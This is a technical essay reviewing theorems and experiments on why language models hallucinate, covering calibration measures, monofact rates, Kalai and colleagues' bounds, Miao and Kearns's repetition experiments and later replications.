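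The lowest misclassification rate is the best any model of the given type could achieve as a classifier, with any threshold. This bound does not include δ.

The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. The classifier then accepts a response with exactly the probability that the model gives it. So it rejects the right answer as often as the model would generate a wrong one, which adds half of the error rate to the misclassification rate. It also accepts some wrong answers, and these add at most 1/(C − 1) times as much. The average misclassification rate over all thresholds is therefore at most

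½ × error rate × C/(C − 1).

Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, and rearranging gives the bound.

Calibration doesn't affect the bound here because any probability the model doesn't give to the right answer goes to a wrong one. If Models A and C had to name a date for every person, both would have an error rate of at least about 0.2 from the 200 unknown birthdays, regardless of δ, and Model B couldn't exist. Calibration therefore matters in this example because models can answer "I don't know".

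Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. They use two prompts, equally common:

- "She lost it and was completely out of …"
- "He lost it and was completely out of …"

The possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind", and only one is valid for each prompt. A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it must give each completion the same probability after either prompt. Used as a classifier, it either accepts a given completion after both prompts or rejects it after both, so it is wrong for one of them. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2 at any threshold, and with C = 2 the lower bound on the generative error rate is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

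The bound is exact here. If the model outputs "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first prompt and 70% on the second, which averages 50%. More training data wouldn't help, because the model can't represent the difference between the prompts. Longer contexts would help, but the data such word-counting models need grows exponentially with context length.

### Other causes of misclassification

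Birthdays and trigrams illustrate two standard reasons why classifiers fail. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from other birthdays. In learning theory, the measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. If each of 1,000 people is paired with one date, any combination of "valid" and "error" labels is possible, since each person may or may not have that birthday. The VC dimension is therefore at least 1,000, and it grows with the number of people. Spelling follows far fewer rules, so a model can learn to recognise correct spelling almost perfectly. The misclassification rate is then close to zero, and the lower bound on generation errors disappears. A model can therefore spell perfectly and still get birthdays wrong.

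Trigram models fail because they are the wrong kind of model, and newer models can fail for a similar reason. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted reliably. DeepSeek-V3's error did not come from a missing fact, as an error about someone's birthday can.

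Limited memory can also make a model a poor classifier. Guo and Li prove that their memory limit applies to any classifier that accepts whatever scores above a threshold, including one that uses generation probabilities as scores. As before, a classifier with 10 bits per fact that accepts every true statement also accepts about 1 in 1,024 false ones. By the above-threshold half of the proof, the model then generates a falsehood at least about once in 1,024 outputs, even if it is miscalibrated.

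The classifier could instead forget some of the facts. If all the facts were equally common and it rejected a fifth of them, Guo and Li's formula would let it reduce the accepted falsehoods to about 1 in 11,000. This would not be worthwhile for a calibrated model that writes text, because the below-threshold half of the proof would raise the lower bound on its errors to nearly 0.2. Forgetting facts makes sense only for a model that outputs "I don't know" in their place.

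Some questions have a fully determined answer that no efficient program can tell from a wrong one, such as a prompt asking for the decryption of a securely encrypted message. For these questions, the theorem gives a high lower bound on the error rate of any calibrated model whose probabilities can be computed efficiently, unless most responses to them in the training text are abstentions.

### How the choice of errors affects the floor

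The set of plausible outputs has to be finite, because the task draws errors uniformly and the threshold depends on how many there are. This is a mild assumption for texts of limited length. But most strings of words are gibberish, and if all of them counted as errors in the task, a random error would nearly always be gibberish, which any model can reject. The misclassification rate would then depend little on plausible falsehoods, and the bound would be of little use. Kalai and colleagues show that nonsense can count towards the error rate as long as the Is-It-Valid task leaves it out.

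Drawing errors uniformly at random can cause the same problem among plausible responses. Suppose a model has learned only the birth month of each of the 200 unknown people and guesses evenly among the month's 30 days. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/30, well above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts the right date and 29 of the 364 wrong ones. It makes a mistake on only 0.8% of all cases, and the lower bound on the model's error rate drops from 0.195 to about 0.010. But the model still gets 29 of every 30 guesses wrong on average, and its actual error rate is 0.193.

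Generating can be much harder than recognising: a model can be wrong on nearly a fifth of all questions even when its classifier is over 99% accurate. Counting only the other 29 dates in the right month as errors would raise the lower bound to about 0.13, much closer to the model's actual error rate. The inequality holds for any error set, but a poor choice makes the bound nearly uninformative, so anyone who applies the theorem has to choose the set well.

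The term v/m needs similar care because it combines the worst cases over all prompts. Adding a single true-or-false question to the thousand birthday questions would make m equal to 1 and cancel the lower bound. An open-ended request with thousands of valid responses would do the same by raising v. Applying the theorem separately to each kind of question, each with its own δ, avoids this problem.

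Kalai and colleagues count a response, such as a biography, as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a single wrong date counts the same under their theorem as a life story that is invented throughout. The theorem also can't cover errors that depend on what the user had in mind. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong for that user, even though nothing in the prompt indicates landlines.

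### Prompts in training and in use

The theorem assumes that the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use. Most pretraining text does not consist of questions with answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic. They expect error rates to be even higher when it does not hold. Errors on unusual prompts support this expectation. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong because it resembles a more common question.

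But the error rate could also be lower in use. If 95% of users' questions were about the 800 people whose birthdays Model A has learned, it would be wrong only 5% of the time, compared with 20% on the training mix.

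## What the calibration term in the bound measures, and when it is small

The lower bound on a model's error rate subtracts δ, so it constrains only models with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such models. Their argument is plausible partly because a small δ is a weak requirement.

As before, T is the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is the difference between q(T) and p(T). Kalai and colleagues compare δ with ways of checking a weather forecaster. The weakest check compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A slightly stronger check, which resembles δ, compares the two on days when the forecast is above some fixed value. Dawid's definition of calibration requires a match at every forecast value.

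In the 100-day rain record, 30 of the forecasts above 0.4 were 0.5 and the other 30 were 0.8. They implied 39 wet days, but there were 33, so the gap is 6 days in 100, or 0.06. The record's binned ECE was 0.08. The gap at one threshold can never exceed the ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the gap but not in the ECE.

This comparison holds only when both numbers describe the same probabilities. The ECE of a chatbot's answers concerns whether the answers are right, not how often they appear in the training text, so a low ECE does not limit δ.

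### Bad models with a δ of zero

δ can be zero even for a model that has learned nothing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the uniform distribution, which assigns every plausible output the same probability. That probability is below 1/|E| because there are more outputs in total than errors, so T is empty and both of its totals are zero.

The table adds two other models. For both, the number of plausible errors is large enough that all the probabilities shown are above the threshold.

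| Model | δ | Mis | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all outputs equal probability | 0 | 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Gives 0.1 and 0.9 to two valid answers that have 0.9 and 0.1 in the training text | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gives 0.4 to the only valid answer and 0.6 to one wrong answer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second model swaps the probabilities of its two answers, but δ is zero because both answers are in T and their total probability is 1 under both q and p. Mis, which puts each answer in its own group and takes half the sum of the gaps, is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The third model is wrong most of the time, but its lower bound is close to zero because its classifier accepts only one of many wrong answers. A small δ therefore doesn't guarantee that the bound is close to the actual error rate.

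### Why δ never exceeds Mis

In these examples δ is never larger than Mis. For text without prompts, this is always true if Mis groups outputs by their exact probability under q:

1. All outputs in a group have the same probability, so the whole group is either above the threshold or not. T is therefore a union of groups.
2. The coarsened distribution p̄ spreads p evenly within each group and leaves the group's total unchanged. It follows that p̄(T) = p(T).
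3. Mis is the total variation distance between q and p̄, so q and p̄ differ by at most Mis on any set, including T.

Therefore

δ = |q(T) − p(T)| = |q(T) − p̄(T)| ≤ Mis(q,p).

Mis is in turn at most the total variation distance between q and p, because summing probabilities within groups can cancel differences between them but not increase them. Subtracting δ therefore gives a lower bound at least as strong as subtracting Mis.

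The inequality can fail with wide bins, because one bin may contain outputs on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a model gives half of all outputs a probability slightly above 1/|E| and the other half a probability slightly below it. With a single bin, Mis is the model's distance from the uniform distribution, which is almost zero. But if all training text falls in the lower-probability half, δ is about 1/2.

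Kalai and Vempala also define a version with bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale. With a width of 10%, the bins run from 1 down to 0.9, from 0.9 down to 0.81, and so on. This version is half the sum of |q(B) − p(B)| over the bins. If a bin edge is at the threshold, the result is again at least δ.

### Rescaling the probabilities above the threshold

Kalai and Vempala used their "yay" model to show that a low cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee calibration. The later papers therefore use a different property, that training has left no easy way to lower the loss further.

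Take any model q, multiply the probability of every output in T by a number s, and renormalise:

q_s(x) = s × q(x)/Z if x is in T, and q(x)/Z otherwise,

where Z = s × q(T) + 1 − q(T). The set T stays fixed as s changes. Outputs in T make up a share p(T) of the training distribution, and their log-probability rises by ln s. Every output loses ln Z. The new loss is therefore

L(q_s) = L(q) − p(T) × ln s + ln Z.

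Its derivative with respect to s is

−p(T)/s + q(T)/Z.

At s = 1, Z is also 1, so the derivative is q(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model that could make this change is not at a minimum.

Suppose q(T) is 0.9 and p(T) is 0.8. The best value of s is 4/9, which brings the model's total for T down to 0.8 and lowers the loss by

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044.

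Suppose a model knows 800 of the thousand birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it says "I don't know" with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the 365 dates. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 0.198. With prompts, the adjustment uses the same s for every prompt but renormalises each prompt separately. As s approaches zero, the probability of "I don't know" for each of those 200 people falls to zero, and the probability of each date rises to 1/365. The cross-entropy loss on each of those questions falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, but the overall error rate rises from about 0.2% to 20%.

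The same adjustment would undo the "yay" model. If "yay" is its only output above the threshold, δ is about 0.99, and shrinking s restores the original model. On a long document this lowers the loss by only a tiny fraction, so the argument depends on training finding even very small improvements.

### Earlier results on loss and calibration

An earlier paper had used the same kind of adjustment on whole texts. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, take any numerical property f of a text, multiply the text's probability by exp(α × f), and renormalise. They prove that the α with the lowest loss makes the average of f the same in the model's output as in real text. They also prove that the loss per text falls by at least

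(original gap in the average of f)² / (2 × the largest variance of f).

If f is 1 for outputs in T and 0 for the rest, then exp(α) is the s in the later argument, and the gap is δ. The variance of f is at most 1/4, so the best rescaling lowers the loss by at least 2δ². If a model's loss is within 0.0002 of the lowest that rescaling could reach, its δ is therefore at most 0.01.

Braverman and colleagues measured a different property, the unpredictability of generated text, and their results are a reason for caution about the assumption. They expressed unpredictability roughly as the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this number was 23.7 on real text but 61.2 on text the model had generated. It also rose for the other three models they tested, with the smallest rise from 28.1 to 34.7. By their theorem, a one-number adjustment could have reduced this gap and lowered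 the loss, so pretraining had missed an easy improvement. These are old models, and a gap in unpredictability need not mean a gap at the threshold in δ.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends the link between smooth calibration error and the post-processing gap from squared error to other losses, for predictors of yes-or-no events. For cross-entropy, the adjustment has to act on the model's scores before they become probabilities. If no such adjustment reduces the cross-entropy by more than g, the smooth calibration error is at most √(g/2).

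They also show that minimising the loss does not guarantee calibration. In their example, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of a positive is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. At the lowest possible loss, cases it gives a probability of 0.80 are positive half the time, and cases it gives 0.85 are always positive. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

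Training keeps calibration error small when the model can adjust its own output. Suppose training minimises squared error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, and a final adjusting step adds at most one unit. Then no such step can reduce the trained predictor's squared error by more than λ, since training would already have added it. The predictor's smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ, or 0.01 if λ is 0.0001. Deep networks can add such a step with a few extra layers, but logistic regression can't.

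Kalai and colleagues cite Błasiok and colleagues for the claim that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration. This claim is too strong without the condition on adjustments, although the rescaling argument that Kalai and colleagues give includes such a condition. Błasiok and colleagues call the link to real networks heuristic and leave cases with more than two possible outcomes to future work.

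### What the argument requires of a language model

The loss in the derivation is an average over p, not over the training data. Suppose the training data covers only the 800 known birthdays, and a model memorises them and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else. Its gap on the training data is zero, because none of those 800 examples penalises the abstentions, but its δ on fresh text is 0.2.

Training can encourage a model to guess only through facts it has not seen before. If training passes through the data only once, every document is new to the model, and a model that puts too little probability on unfamiliar dates has a higher loss each time one appears. Błasiok and colleagues mention single-pass training of language models as a case where it is reasonable to treat the training loss and the loss on new text as equal.

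A language model also has to make the adjustment one token at a time. Let g(a) be the probability that a response beginning with the text a will end up in T. After a, the rescaled probability of the next token w is

q(w given a) × [1 + (s − 1) × g(aw)] / [1 + (s − 1) × g(a)].

So the model must be able to estimate, while still writing, whether the finished response will be above the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration over meanings, showing that once a model can compute these intermediate probabilities, a small added circuit can make the adjustment. The estimate is easy for the birthday question, because the first token already separates "I don't know" from a date. It is much harder for a long document or a chain of reasoning, so the argument for a small δ is weaker there.

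### Estimating δ from samples

δ needs no bins. Kalai and colleagues describe how an auditor could estimate it:

1. Draw texts from the training distribution and generate an equal number with the model.
2. Compute the model's probability for every text in both samples.
3. Find the share of each sample above the threshold and take the difference.

With 10,000 texts of each kind, the standard error is at most 0.007, so the estimate would usually be within 0.014 of the truth.

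The inputs are hard to obtain. The threshold depends on the number of plausible errors, which is 364 for a birthday but unknown for a biography. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities and a sample of the training text, neither of which outsiders can usually get for a commercial model. The theorem for arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact has one wording, but a real model divides the probability of a date among many sentences. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this may make generative calibration intractable to measure, and suggest using synthetic data in which every fact has a standard form.

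δ can also jump, as ECE can. Model A, which guesses evenly among 365 dates for the 200 unknown people, gives each date slightly less than the threshold of 1/364. If it gave the right dates very slightly more than 1/364, they would all enter T. p(T) would rise from 0.8 to 1 while q(T) stayed near 0.8, so δ would go from 0 to about 0.2, although the model would still be wrong on nearly 20% of questions. Training should remove a gap of this kind, because increasing s would now reveal the right dates and cut the loss sharply. An auditor could check for such jumps by repeating the count at several nearby thresholds.

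Kalai and colleagues say that an auditor could do all this "trivially", but they report no value of δ for any model.

### What the GPT-4 plots can support

Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that pretrained models satisfy related forms of calibration, but they do not measure the term itself. Their main evidence is a pair of GPT-4 plots in which, according to their caption, the plausible responses are just A, B, C or D.

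The first plot can be used to estimate an upper limit on δ for that test. Each question has three wrong options, so the threshold is 1/3. If the printed ECE of 0.007 is an average over all four options, the gaps add up to 0.028 per question. Half of that is excess and half is shortfall, so δ is at most about 0.014, unless errors cancel within the bins. That is small, but the test has one right option per question and no way to abstain, which is the one setting where Kalai and colleagues have another bound that doesn't contain δ.

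The free-form answers that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are closer to the case that matters, and most base models were well calibrated on them. But those tests check only the most common answer to each question, whereas T includes every answer above the threshold. Fifty replies per question are also too few to tell whether an answer's probability is above a threshold of 0.27%, since an answer that appears once already has an estimated probability of 2%. These results make a small δ more believable for short factual answers from base models, but they don't establish how small it is.

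The second GPT-4 plot is even weaker evidence. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala cited the model's poorer calibration after reinforcement learning as a sign that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration. The theorem predicts a large δ for a model that avoids errors by abstaining, but a test whose only responses are A, B, C and D doesn't allow abstention, so the poorer calibration on it must have another cause.

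### An honest model that counts as miscalibrated

Model B answers correctly for 800 birthdays and outputs "I don't know" for the other 200, so its δ is 0.2. Suppose that, when asked for a best guess and a confidence, it gives the 800 correct dates with 100% confidence and a random date with about 0.3% confidence for each of the other 200. Its stated confidence is then perfectly calibrated.

There is no contradiction, because stated confidence is judged against the truth, while δ compares the model with its training text. The people who wrote that text knew the birthdays they wrote about. A model that doesn't know them can give dates as often as those writers did only by making dates up.

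Conversely, a model can have zero calibration error and a 100% hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time.

This explains their remark that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The remark refers to generative calibration, so it doesn't excuse overconfidence. It applies only where the model can't tell valid responses from errors. In the birthday example, where the misclassification rate is 0.1, a model that makes no errors must have a δ of at least 0.195.

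### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They are replying to several writers, including Nicola Jones in *Nature* and Lauren Leffer in *Scientific American*, who had argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated as a model of text.

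In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues add that a model doesn't have to be large to recognize what it can't answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence. They also compare OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. The two models had almost the same accuracy, at 22% and 24%, but GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

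The counterexample refutes the literal claim, but a program with a fixed list of answers isn't what most people mean by a language model. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because a model built to cover everything true will sometimes state something false, as Kalavasis and colleagues proved for their setting. Kalai and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, saying that some questions are unanswerable and that a reliable model must decline them. "Only for base models" also slightly overstates the problem for base models, which need not err on facts they can recognise reliably.

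### Behavioural calibration

If honest models should have a large δ, developers need another standard for them. Vempala's talk proposes behavioural calibration, which means that the model should answer when its chance of being right is above a stated target t, and say "I don't know" otherwise. The 2025 paper's definition mistakenly reverses the inequality. Under the open-rubric scoring, which deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, this policy gets the highest expected score at every target.

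Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40% of questions, an 80% chance on 30%, and a 30% chance on the remaining 30%. The table gives its average score under three policies.

| Policy | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.16 | −1.90 |
| Answers only when 95% sure | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Adjusts to the stated target | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

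Neither fixed policy is best for every penalty, so without a stated target, the ranking of a bold model and a cautious one depends on a penalty not specified to either model.

An auditor can test for behavioural calibration by comparing right and wrong answers across confidence thresholds. The test doesn't require token probabilities, training text or a count of plausible errors, and it works however many ways there are to word an answer. But it does require someone to state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely put one in their prompts. Without one, the model has to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be.

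## Training experiments that change calibration on purpose

According to the theorems, a model with gaps in its knowledge has to be miscalibrated to avoid stating falsehoods, but miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer falsehoods. Researchers have to train models and alter their calibration to find out how this affects the rate of falsehoods in practice.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments of this kind. They studied the three main quantities in Kalai and Vempala's bound: the hallucination rate, the monofact rate and Mis. They preferred this bound to the later one because an experimenter can set the monofact rate through the training data, whereas the misclassification rate used in the later bound is harder to control.

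### Film facts in a bigram model

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous item. Each training example was a film fact from IMDb, made up of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A model trained on 10,000 examples then generated 10,000 statements, and any statement outside the full set of true facts counted as a hallucination.

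A bigram model makes mistakes by combining parts of different facts. After "Zendaya", it may continue with any film that lists Zendaya as co-star, whoever the first actor was. It then picks the year from the genre alone. As with the trigram models, some of its errors therefore come from its short context rather than from gaps in the data. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer contexts hallucinated less but showed the same relationships.

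To control the monofact rate, they copied each true fact a random number of times and drew the training examples from the enlarged list. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts get very many copies:

chance of more than x copies = x^(−γ), for x ≥ 1.

When γ is 1, one fact in 100 gets more than 100 copies. When γ is 4, only one in 100 million does. The training data therefore contains many repeats when γ is low and mostly facts that appear once when γ is high. Bell-shaped distributions of copies could not produce this range, because the monofact rate stayed between about 70% and 90% whatever their settings.

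As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, miscalibration increased and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

### Why a slope of one half fits the bound

These models were not calibrated, so their hallucination rate need not rise as fast as the monofact rate. The lower bound is roughly the monofact rate minus Mis, so the two rates would rise equally fast only in models that stayed calibrated and whose hallucination rate equaled the bound.

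At a monofact rate of 100%, almost every new example drawn from p would be a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model would therefore put nearly all its probability on unseen statements, and nearly all of those would be false. But about half of the bigram model's statements were true. The model could rarely have matched unseen films by chance, so most of its true statements must have been copies of training examples. It gave about half its probability to training facts that together have almost no probability under p, so its miscalibration was large.

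The bound gives a similar figure. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the allowance for error in the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.06. If we leave aside the lucky-guess term, a hallucination rate of 0.5 at a monofact rate of 1 requires

Mis ≥ 1 − 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44.

So the slope of one half is specific to these bigram models and this way of making data. Miao and Kearns tried to estimate general coefficients for the two terms but gave up because they varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data. They treat the bound as a guide to which quantities should change together, which is sensible because a proved inequality doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

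### Repeating some of the examples

In the first experiment the monofact rate and miscalibration changed together, so it can't show what miscalibration does by itself. In the second, Miao and Kearns trained a bigram model on 5,000 examples, then counted some of them a second time. This made the model overconfident about the repeated facts.

The theorem covers any training method, including one that uses some examples twice. The bound still uses the monofact rate of the original 5,000 examples, so that rate stays fixed while Mis changes. Counting every example twice has no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities the same.

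Repeating the first 312 examples sharply increased miscalibration, which stayed high as more examples were repeated and returned to its starting level as the repeated set approached the whole training set. Hallucination moved in the opposite direction, with the largest reductions, up to 50%, in training sets with many monofacts.

This effect is surprisingly strong. Counting 312 of the 5,000 examples twice raises their share of the total only from 6% to 12%. If the model wrote more often about those films and never made a mistake about them, its hallucination rate would fall by about 12%. Larger reductions must come from changes in how the model continues items that several films share, and it isn't obvious why those changes should usually help, since repeating one drama from 1994 also makes the model more likely to date other dramas to 1994.

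### The direction of miscalibration

Miscalibration and hallucination rose together in the first experiment and moved in opposite directions in the second. These results are consistent because Mis measures only the size of a gap, not its direction.

In the world with a million facts, the model that only repeats facts it has seen has a Mis of 0.2 and never hallucinates. A model that spreads a probability of 0.4 over the unseen candidates, twice their total under p, also has a Mis of 0.2, but it hallucinates almost 40% of the time. Only the first kind of miscalibration, which moves probability towards seen facts, reduces errors.

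Miao and Kearns make the same point about what they call "polarity", the relative direction of the gaps in different bins. When they compared bigram models with different monofact rates, they found that the hallucination rate varied with polarity as well as with the total size of the gaps.

### A substitute for Mis that needs no knowledge of p

Outside a laboratory nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate Mis. Miao and Kearns propose a replacement based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They sort statements into bins by the model's probability and compare each bin's share of the training examples, p̂(B), with its share of the model's probability, q(B):

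D = Σ p̂(B) × ln( p̂(B)/q(B) ).

D is zero when each bin's share of the training examples equals its share of the model's probability. They chose D because it is closely related to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose two bins hold 80% and 20% of the training examples but 90% and 10% of the model's probability. Then D is 0.044, the same amount the loss fell when rescaling corrected a model with q(T) = 0.9 and p(T) = 0.8.

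Their new bound, with b for the number of bins, is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − √(D/2) − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(12/η)/n) − √((b ln 2 + ln(2/η))/(2n)).

The derivation splits Mis into two gaps. The first is between the model and the training sample, and Pinsker's inequality limits it to at most √(D/2). In the example this bound is 0.149, while the actual total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 0.1. The second gap is between the training sample and p, and the last term allows for it. With 200 bins and 99% confidence, that term is 0.027 for 100,000 examples and 0.085 for 10,000.

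However, the bound fails as stated. The allowance for the second gap is valid only for bins fixed before the sample is drawn, but here the bins depend on the model, which depends on the sample. In the world with a million facts, the model that repeats only the facts it has seen puts all its probability in the bin of seen facts. Every training example is also in that bin, so D is 0. The formula then gives a floor of about 0.16 at 99% confidence, even though this model never states a falsehood.

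Measuring p̂ on fresh texts would correct the bound. A fifth of those texts would state facts to which this model assigns zero probability, so D would be infinite and the lower bound on errors would disappear, as it should.

The mistake doesn't affect the experimental results, because Miao and Kearns knew p in their experiments and reported Mis itself. They also found that D closely tracked Mis across their bigram models. But a bigram model splices facts and so never matches its training data perfectly, whereas a large network that memorises it could have a small D and a large Mis.

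### Invented biographies

The third set of experiments used real language models, GPT-2 and Google's T5, though both are old and small. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on biographies of invented people, again repeating the biographies according to a Pareto distribution. They separately measured how often the models wrote false biographical details and how accurately the models completed a prompt about a person. At lower monofact rates, the models again hallucinated less, and they also spent less time on the plateaus where learning stalls.

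They then chose examples at random and repeated them during training. In a run with a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% without changing accuracy on prompts. When training continued without the repetition, accuracy slowly improved but hallucination stayed high. Repetition reduced hallucination significantly in six of the eight configurations they tested.

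The effect of repetition depended on its timing, but not consistently. In GPT-2, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8% to 10%. The bound doesn't predict this difference because it doesn't take the order of training into account. The 40% figure is a best case, and a developer couldn't assume that a recipe that worked on one model would work on another.

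Much of the 40% reduction could also come from the model writing more often about the people in the repeated examples. If 5% of the examples appear ten times each and the rest once, the repeated ones make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the training text. If the model writes about those people in that proportion, gets them all right, and is as unreliable as before about everyone else, its hallucination rate falls by about 34%. Under this explanation, the model has learned nothing that would help it answer questions about anyone else, which fits the unchanged accuracy on prompts.

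It would also mean less variety. Finding out how much of the reduction is of this kind would require counting errors separately for people whose biographies were repeated and those whose biographies weren't.

Miao and Kearns present their results as a challenge to the common practice of removing duplicates from training data, which developers adopted to limit memorisation and help models generalise. Their experiments are too small to overturn that practice. Exact copies may not be the best form of repetition, either. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also used synthetic biographies, with 25 templates for each attribute. Models acquired knowledge they could use flexibly only when the order of the attributes changed between versions of a biography, and some variety in wording helped.

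The version published in February 2026 lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, matching the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. An earlier version thanks Kalai for discussions. Few people know the theorem better than Kalai and Vempala, but they had an interest in seeing it confirmed, so replication by others matters more than usual.

### A replication, and the effect of noise

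In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) reran the bigram experiment on a smaller scale. Each fact paired a person with a food and a place. They made 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements true and trained each model on 200 examples. They repeated the chosen facts ten times instead of once. Hallucination fell only modestly, and it didn't fall steadily as they repeated more facts.

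They also miscalibrated the model in an untargeted way, by adding random noise to the count of every possible pair of items. This gave some probability to pairs that never occurred in training. The more noise they added, the more the model hallucinated.

The replication supports the claim about direction but can't test the bound itself. With only 11.5 false statements for each true one, the lucky-guess term at 90% confidence is 2.6, which is larger than the maximum possible hallucination rate of 1.

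The noise imitates differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence a model. Ramesh and colleagues used the real method to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote its own articles, and an automatic checker compared their claims with the originals. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J's original training data, the checker found support for 37.7% of claims without privacy protection, 33.8% with moderate protection and 31.6% with stricter protection. The first drop was not statistically significant. In a larger comparison, Google's VaultGemma, which had privacy protection throughout pretraining, scored 43.2% on the same topics, compared with 49.4% for a model with twice as many parameters and the same mixture of training data.

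The private versions of GPT-J also spread their probability over more possible next tokens, as the noisy bigram models did. Miscalibration may not be the cause of the extra falsehoods, because noise also stops a model from learning. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared 15 times in total, but under strict privacy protection it failed to learn facts that appeared 900 times. A model that has learned fewer facts will hallucinate more even if its calibration doesn't change, and the researchers didn't measure Mis on the larger models.

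### Repetition in larger models

Evidence from larger models mostly concerns how often facts are repeated. The first version of Miao and Kearns's paper tested Google's Gemini without training it. They put more than 1,000 invented sentences into the prompt and asked for more like them. Each sentence combined six made-up details, including a ten-digit number and a random string of characters. The share of false sentences rose as the monofact rate in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. Nobody could guess such details, so the test measured how often Gemini copied a sentence instead of inventing one. The published version replaced this test with the biographies.

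*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for references to computer science papers, in a format that didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. A paper's citation count, a rough guide to how often it appears in training text, was strongly correlated with the accuracy of the reference. For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, the details were almost word for word correct.

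This is only a correlation, and nobody altered the model's calibration, but it bears on why models invent references. The monofact theorem doesn't apply to most papers, because few appear only once in the training data. If references only become reliable at around 1,000 citations, missing facts can't be the main cause of the errors, and limited memory is a better candidate.

### Discoveries from the same unseen facts

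Moving probability towards seen facts is a drawback if the model is meant to find new ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the bound to this case in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, a model has almost no chance of making one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume a frontier, a set of unseen candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. The remaining unseen statements are nearly all false. If ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier, and we ignore the small error terms,

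α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − Mis) ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β × (monofact rate + Mis).

With a monofact rate of 0.2, a Mis of 0.05, ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the expected discovery rate is between 0.0075 and 0.075. Miscalibration widens the range at both ends. If half the frontier candidates are true, the model will produce, on average, one false statement from the frontier for every discovery. The bounds don't give usable numbers for a real field, because α and β are hard to estimate.

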